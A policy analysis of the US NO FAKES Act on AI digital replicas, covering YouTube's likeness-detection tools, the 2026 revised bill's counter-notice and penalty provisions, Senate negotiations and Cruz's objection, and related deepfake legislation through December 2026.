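Without Amazon, about 400,000 reports remain for 2025, roughly six times the 2024 total. More than 7,000 reports concerned users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and more than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it. These categories are much closer to what Blackburn was describing. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and works to get them removed, also found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The problem is growing, but the CyberTipline total is a bad measure of how fast.

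### YouTube's tools

Carlos said that since 2024, anyone has been able to ask YouTube to remove a video that uses an AI copy of their face or voice. The person or their legal representative fills in a web form, and YouTube's trust and safety team checks that the person is uniquely identifiable, for example by their image, voice or full name. The team then considers whether the person consented and whether the public has an interest in the video.

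Google also uses SynthID, which hides a watermark in the output of its AI tools. In an image, it changes the pixels in a pattern that Google's software can detect but a viewer would not notice. SynthID identifies only material from Google's generators, so it would not flag a voice cloned on any of the six services that Consumer Reports tested.

The standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) attaches a signed record to a file, showing where the file came from and how it has been edited. YouTube uses this technology to label some videos "Captured with a camera". The label can help viewers trust a genuine video, but a missing label doesn't show that a video is fake, because most genuine videos have no such record and copying a file can remove it. YouTube also requires uploaders to disclose realistic AI-made content, but scammers have a strong incentive not to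 comply.

The complaint form helps only people who know that a fake exists. The "likeness ID" pilot addressed this weakness. Participants let YouTube scan their face and voice, and its software searched the platform for matches. YouTube said the pilot gave access to "some of the world's most influential figures". Such people are the most likely to have staff looking for fakes already, whereas Coons and Blackburn wanted to protect everyone. In October 2025 YouTube began opening the tool, by then called likeness detection, to creators in its Partner Program, who earn money from their videos.

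### What Carlos could not answer

Blackburn asked about YouTube's removal times, and Carlos offered to follow up. Those times were the best available guide to how quickly platforms would act under the bill.

Hawley then asked why YouTube had monetised videos that taught people to make pornographic deepfakes of women. He cited a *Forbes* report of more than 100 videos, with millions of views, that showcased such deepfakes and included tutorials. Carlos, YouTube's head of music policy, said the company's policies prohibited this content, but she did not know how many such videos existed or how much advertising money they had made. She also could not say why YouTube seemed to act only after videos went viral, or whether a victim could claim a share of the revenue. She repeatedly explained that she worked on music policy, which was a fair answer, but YouTube had chosen to send her to a hearing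 that was also about sexual abuse.

Hawley ended by saying that YouTube was surely making billions "off of this". If he meant the tutorials, his figure was far too high. Assuming 10 million views and $5 per thousand views, they would have earned $50,000, and YouTube's 45% share would be $22,500. The more damaging point, if *Forbes* was right, is that YouTube ran advertisements on them at all. The NO FAKES Act would not have solved this problem, because a tutorial that shows no recognisable person is not a digital replica.

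On AI training, Carlos did not say whether the data that YouTube shares with Google includes uploaded music, or whether an artist who had accepted the terms of service could refuse.

Senators had five days to submit written questions, and witnesses then had ten days to reply. The Senate Judiciary Committee's published record lists no written answers from Carlos. The only item in its appendix is the letter from the streaming association DiMA.

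## The bill after the hearing, June 2025 to December 2026

The first dispute after the hearing was about state law. On 22 May 2025, the day after the hearing, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Price, Brookman and Blackburn had opposed this moratorium at the hearing.

Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate. In late June he and Blackburn agreed on a five-year version. It exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Almost any company sued under Tennessee's ELVIS Act could have argued that the law imposed such a burden. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to delete the moratorium,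 with only Tillis, her fellow sponsor of NO FAKES, voting against.

Blackburn wanted federal protections in place before any preemption, but she did not object to preemption itself. A year later, the White House made an offer on roughly those terms.

### The counter-notice

On 20 May 2026 the sponsors introduced a revised bill, S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House. Sixteen senators had signed on by the time it left committee, eight from each party. TikTok had joined YouTube and OpenAI in supporting it.

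The main addition to the bill was the counter-notice that Ramsey and Davies had asked for. The text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) makes a counter-notice much harder to send than the original notice.

| | Notice from the person depicted | Counter-notice from the uploader |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Physical or electronic | Physical, witnessed in person by a notary |
| Statement under penalty of perjury | Only for an agent, who must swear to having authority | A good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake |
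| Position on the exclusions | A statement that none applies | If relying on one, a short explanation of why it applies |
| Lawsuits | No advance commitment | Consent to a federal court's jurisdiction and to receiving legal papers |
| Minimum penalty for a knowing falsehood | $25,000 | $25,000 |

The strangest requirement is that a notary witness the counter-notice, since the DMCA, the copyright law the process is modelled on, accepts an electronic signature. The words "in person" also seem to rule out notarisation by video call, which most states now allow. A platform that plans to restore the material must send the complainant a copy of the counter-notice, including the uploader's address and telephone number, so an anonymous satirist would have to identify herself to the politician she had mocked.

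*Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) states that a platform restores the material if the complainant does not sue within 14 days. But the bill makes restoration optional, and requires a platform that "opts to replace" the material to wait at least 14 days. A platform that ignored the counter-notice would lose nothing under the bill, whereas under the DMCA it would lose its protection against a claim by the uploader.

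Even so, the change is an improvement. A platform that restored a parody after the wait would keep its safe harbour from damages. Under the 2025 bill, it would keep that protection only if the uploader had filed a federal lawsuit.

### False notices

The 2026 bill also fixes the flaw in the penalty for false notices. Under the 2025 bill, a sender had to consider in good faith only whether the material was a digital replica. Now the sender must also state that the exclusions, such as those for satire and news, do not apply. Failing to consider this in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. Kamala Harris, for example, would have to consider whether the hammer-and-sickle image was satire before demanding its removal.

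The sender would owe nothing if she considered the question honestly and got it wrong, but if she never considered it, she would owe $25,000 or the injured party's losses and legal costs, whichever was greater. The uploader would have to sue to collect and prove that she had not considered the question, which will be difficult unless she used an automated system or sent notices in bulk.

The same penalty applies to counter-notices, where it could discourage people with good claims. An individual who knowingly posts an unauthorised replica owes $5,000 per work, but a careless counter-notice about the same post would cost five times as much. Most uploaders who had thought about the exclusions would be safe, but a cautious person without a lawyer may not want to take the risk.

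### Libraries, researchers and streaming services

The bill now exempts nonprofit libraries and archives that are open to the public or to outside researchers, if they acquired their collections lawfully. It also exempts accredited nonprofit educational institutions when they are not seeking commercial advantage. Both exemptions cover employees while they are doing their jobs.

*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, describes this as an exemption for "libraries, archives, and research institutions", but the bill's text is narrower. A university laboratory that published a set of deepfakes for testing detection software would be exempt, but a company or an independent research group that is not an accredited school would not be. The company and the independent group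 could still make replicas and study them privately, since the bill restricts only making them public.

The streaming services got most of what Davies had requested. A music service that carries only songs from labels and distributors can now avoid liability by promptly removing a replica once it learns of it. The staydown duty applies to a music service only if it offers a significant amount of user-uploaded recordings, so accepting an artist's album cover no longer triggers the duty. The bill also states explicitly that a distributor can be liable for supplying an unauthorised replica to a streaming service. Davies called the new version "a positive step forward" but said that some issues remained.

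### What the committee added

The Judiciary Committee rewrote parts of the bill in June. One edit addresses Rothman's complaint that a manager could license a singer's voice without the singer knowing, by requiring a living adult to sign the licence personally. A representative can still sign for a child, with a court's approval. Another prevents creditors from seizing a living person's right through bankruptcy or a court order.

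The committee also made it easier for performers' heirs to keep the right. Heirs must still show public use of the voice or likeness to renew the right after ten years, but having an old recording or film on sale now counts. This partly answers Rothman's other objection, that the bill rewarded families for exploiting the dead, because a singer's children would not have to license an AI version of their parent to keep the right. The right would also last the full 70 years for almost any performer whose work still sells. Frank Sinatra died in 1998, and his heirs could register within 90 days of the law taking effect and, with renewals, control replicas of his voice until 2068.

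Under a third change, people who create a realistic synthetic voice or face that resembles a stranger's would not be liable if the resemblance was purely coincidental and the stranger either was not publicly known or had a likeness without commercial value. This seems necessary because, in a country of more than 300 million people, nearly any invented voice will sound like somebody's.

### The White House offer

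In June 2026 the White House was negotiating with senators over a larger package, according to an Axios story cited in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and in return pass NO FAKES, age-verification rules and the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), another bill that Blackburn sponsors.

Blackburn led the work on the text. Her spokesperson described it as "limited subject-area preemption" of some AI and child-safety laws, which is more modest than a three-year block. The two descriptions might refer to different stages of the negotiation, or one side may have been presenting the proposal more favourably. Either way, the trade fitted her 2025 position, since Congress would replace state protections and not just suspend them.

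The White House had its own reasons to accept NO FAKES. Its legislative framework for AI, quoted in the RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, recommended a federal law on digital replicas with clear exceptions for parody, satire and news. It also recommended that Congress stop people from using such a law "to stifle free speech online".

The package did not become law. Over the summer Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that it had no realistic path through the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting. He was probably right, because the Senate had rejected a moratorium almost unanimously a year earlier, and the package needed support both from people who wanted fewer AI rules and from people who wanted more. As part of the package, NO FAKES would also have faced the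 opponents of three other proposals.

### A unanimous vote with reservations

The Judiciary Committee approved NO FAKES on its own on 18 June 2026, by unanimous voice vote. Shortly before the vote, EFF's *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) urged the public to oppose the bill, calling it another layer of internet censorship.

The committee was less united than the vote suggested. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) names four members who voiced concerns, mostly about free speech: the Republicans Mike Lee, Eric Schmitt and Cruz, and the Democrat Alex Padilla. Lee thought the text might "inadvertently chill free speech" and offered to work on it with the sponsors. Padilla said the revision had substantially improved the bill, but that the duties the bill imposes still needed adjusting for streaming services, video game developers and platforms of different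 sizes. The committee had already excluded material that players create inside a video game from the bill's definition of user uploads.

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, told Roll Call that the bill would encourage platforms to remove lawful material, that the counter-notice was unworkable, and that the sponsors had failed to deliver the single national standard they promised. The complaint about the counter-notice is fair with regard to the notary requirement, though deleting a few words would fix that. The complaint about the national standard is correct, because the bill still leaves many state laws in force.

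Committee members with reservations can let a bill through and keep negotiating, but the procedure the sponsors chose on the Senate floor meant that any senator with one of those reservations could block it.

### Cruz's objection

On 30 September 2026 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, saying it was not ready. He asked whether it might cover the AI-generated images and videos that Trump shares on social media, or satire from *The Onion*, and offered to keep working with Blackburn.

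Coons answered that the bill had been through hearings, technical review and a committee vote, and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". This answered the charge of haste well, but not the point about *The Onion*. Blackburn said the bill posed no threat to free speech and described it as a tool against online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. That does not answer Cruz either, because the bill covers far more than scams and online fraud is already a crime.

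Raw Story describes the dispute as part of a feud between Cruz and Blackburn that goes back to the failed moratorium deal. That history may have made an agreement harder, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since Cruz had raised concerns about speech in June. Other AI bills failed the same way. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Cruz made one of those objections. In the previous Congress, he had supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act when Booker's single objection stopped it.

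### Would the bill suppress satire of a mayor?

AI videos that mock politicians such as Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass are a good test of Cruz's worry about satire. The bill's wording makes it fairly clear how the bill would apply to most of them.

A video that turned Bass into an obvious cartoon would fall outside the bill, because a digital replica has to be highly realistic. A lifelike video would count as a replica, labelled or not, and would need to qualify for the exclusion for "bona fide" satire and criticism. Mocking how a mayor runs her city is a very clear case of that.

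The hard case is a realistic video in which Bass calmly confesses to taking bribes, with nothing to suggest a joke. Its maker could call it criticism, and Bass could reply that tricking voters is not criticism or any other bona fide use. The bill's text does not settle who would be right. But a bill about deepfakes ought to cover some videos of that kind, so the uncertainty is a weak argument against it.

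Cruz's objection is therefore weak as a complaint about the exclusions but much stronger as one about the takedown process. Suppose the law had been in force and Bass's office had sent a notice about a plainly satirical video on 25 October 2026. A platform that kept the video up would have risked at least $25,000 if a court later disagreed that it was satire. If the platform had taken it down that day, the uploader would have needed a notary. To keep its safe harbour, the platform would then have had to wait at least 14 days before restoring the video, by which time the 3 November election would have been over.

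Congress could remove much of this problem with a short amendment. The bill already reduces damages for a platform that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica, and the amendment would extend that protection to a platform that reasonably believed an exclusion applied. YouTube could then leave an obvious parody online without risking $25,000 if its judgement proved wrong. The committee's version does not include this change, although it would answer Cruz's objection more directly than anything the sponsors said on the floor.

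### The DEFIANCE Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The DEFIANCE Act, a narrower bill, got further than NO FAKES. It would let people sue over nonconsensual AI-generated intimate images of themselves. It would also let them sue someone who made or possessed deepfake pornography of them and intended to share it. NO FAKES would not allow the second kind of suit because it does not cover private creation.

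The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent in January 2026. It had passed an earlier version in 2024, but that bill died in the House. The House had still not taken up the new bill by 17 November, when the television personality Paris Hilton and other campaigners held a press conference to demand a vote (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

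The contrast with NO FAKES supports Ramsey's 2024 advice to write separate claims for separate harms. No senator wanted to defend sexual deepfakes on the floor, but a bill that covers both pornography and political comedy gives opponents an easy example to object to. Splitting NO FAKES up would have lost it allies, however, because the record labels and actors' unions that campaigned for it want protection for performers, which a bill about intimate images does not provide.

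The DEFIANCE Act would also fill the gap Price identified in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which gives victims no right to sue. For now, if a platform ignores a removal request, the person who made it has to rely on the FTC. By early December 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour rule had applied for just over six months. Records of how many requests platforms received, and how many concerned lawful material, would be the best evidence yet on whether NO FAKES would lead to excessive removals. The comparison would be imperfect because it is usually easier to decide whether an image is intimate than whether a video is satire.

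### The position in early December 2026

NO FAKES was on the Senate's calendar but had not passed either chamber. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill by late June, when Donaldson described its progress. Even if the Senate had passed the bill by unanimous consent, it would still have had to pass the House, which was the harder step.

The annual defence bill is the usual last chance for legislation that cannot get its own vote. Senators had used it for a different online-safety measure, by Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin. That measure would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp's account of the online-safety proposals linked to the defence bill does not mention NO FAKES.

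This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then expires, so the sponsors would have to introduce NO FAKES again and take it back through committee. The Senate would also have to pass the DEFIANCE Act again.

Democrats will control the next Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Those powers matter more for NO FAKES than the added seats, because the bill already had support from both parties but no scheduled vote. Cruz could still block unanimous consent from the minority. Senate leaders would then need several days of floor time and 60 votes to end debate, including four Republicans if every Democrat voted yes. Eight Republicans sponsored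 the 2026 bill, though not all of them will be in the next Senate.

Tillis, one of those leaving, chose not to run again. Durbin, a cosponsor of NO FAKES and the lead sponsor of the DEFIANCE Act, is retiring. Blackburn ran for governor of Tennessee and Klobuchar for governor of Minnesota, and each would have to give up her Senate seat if she won. Losing Blackburn would probably hurt the bill most, since she was its link to both Nashville's music industry and the White House.
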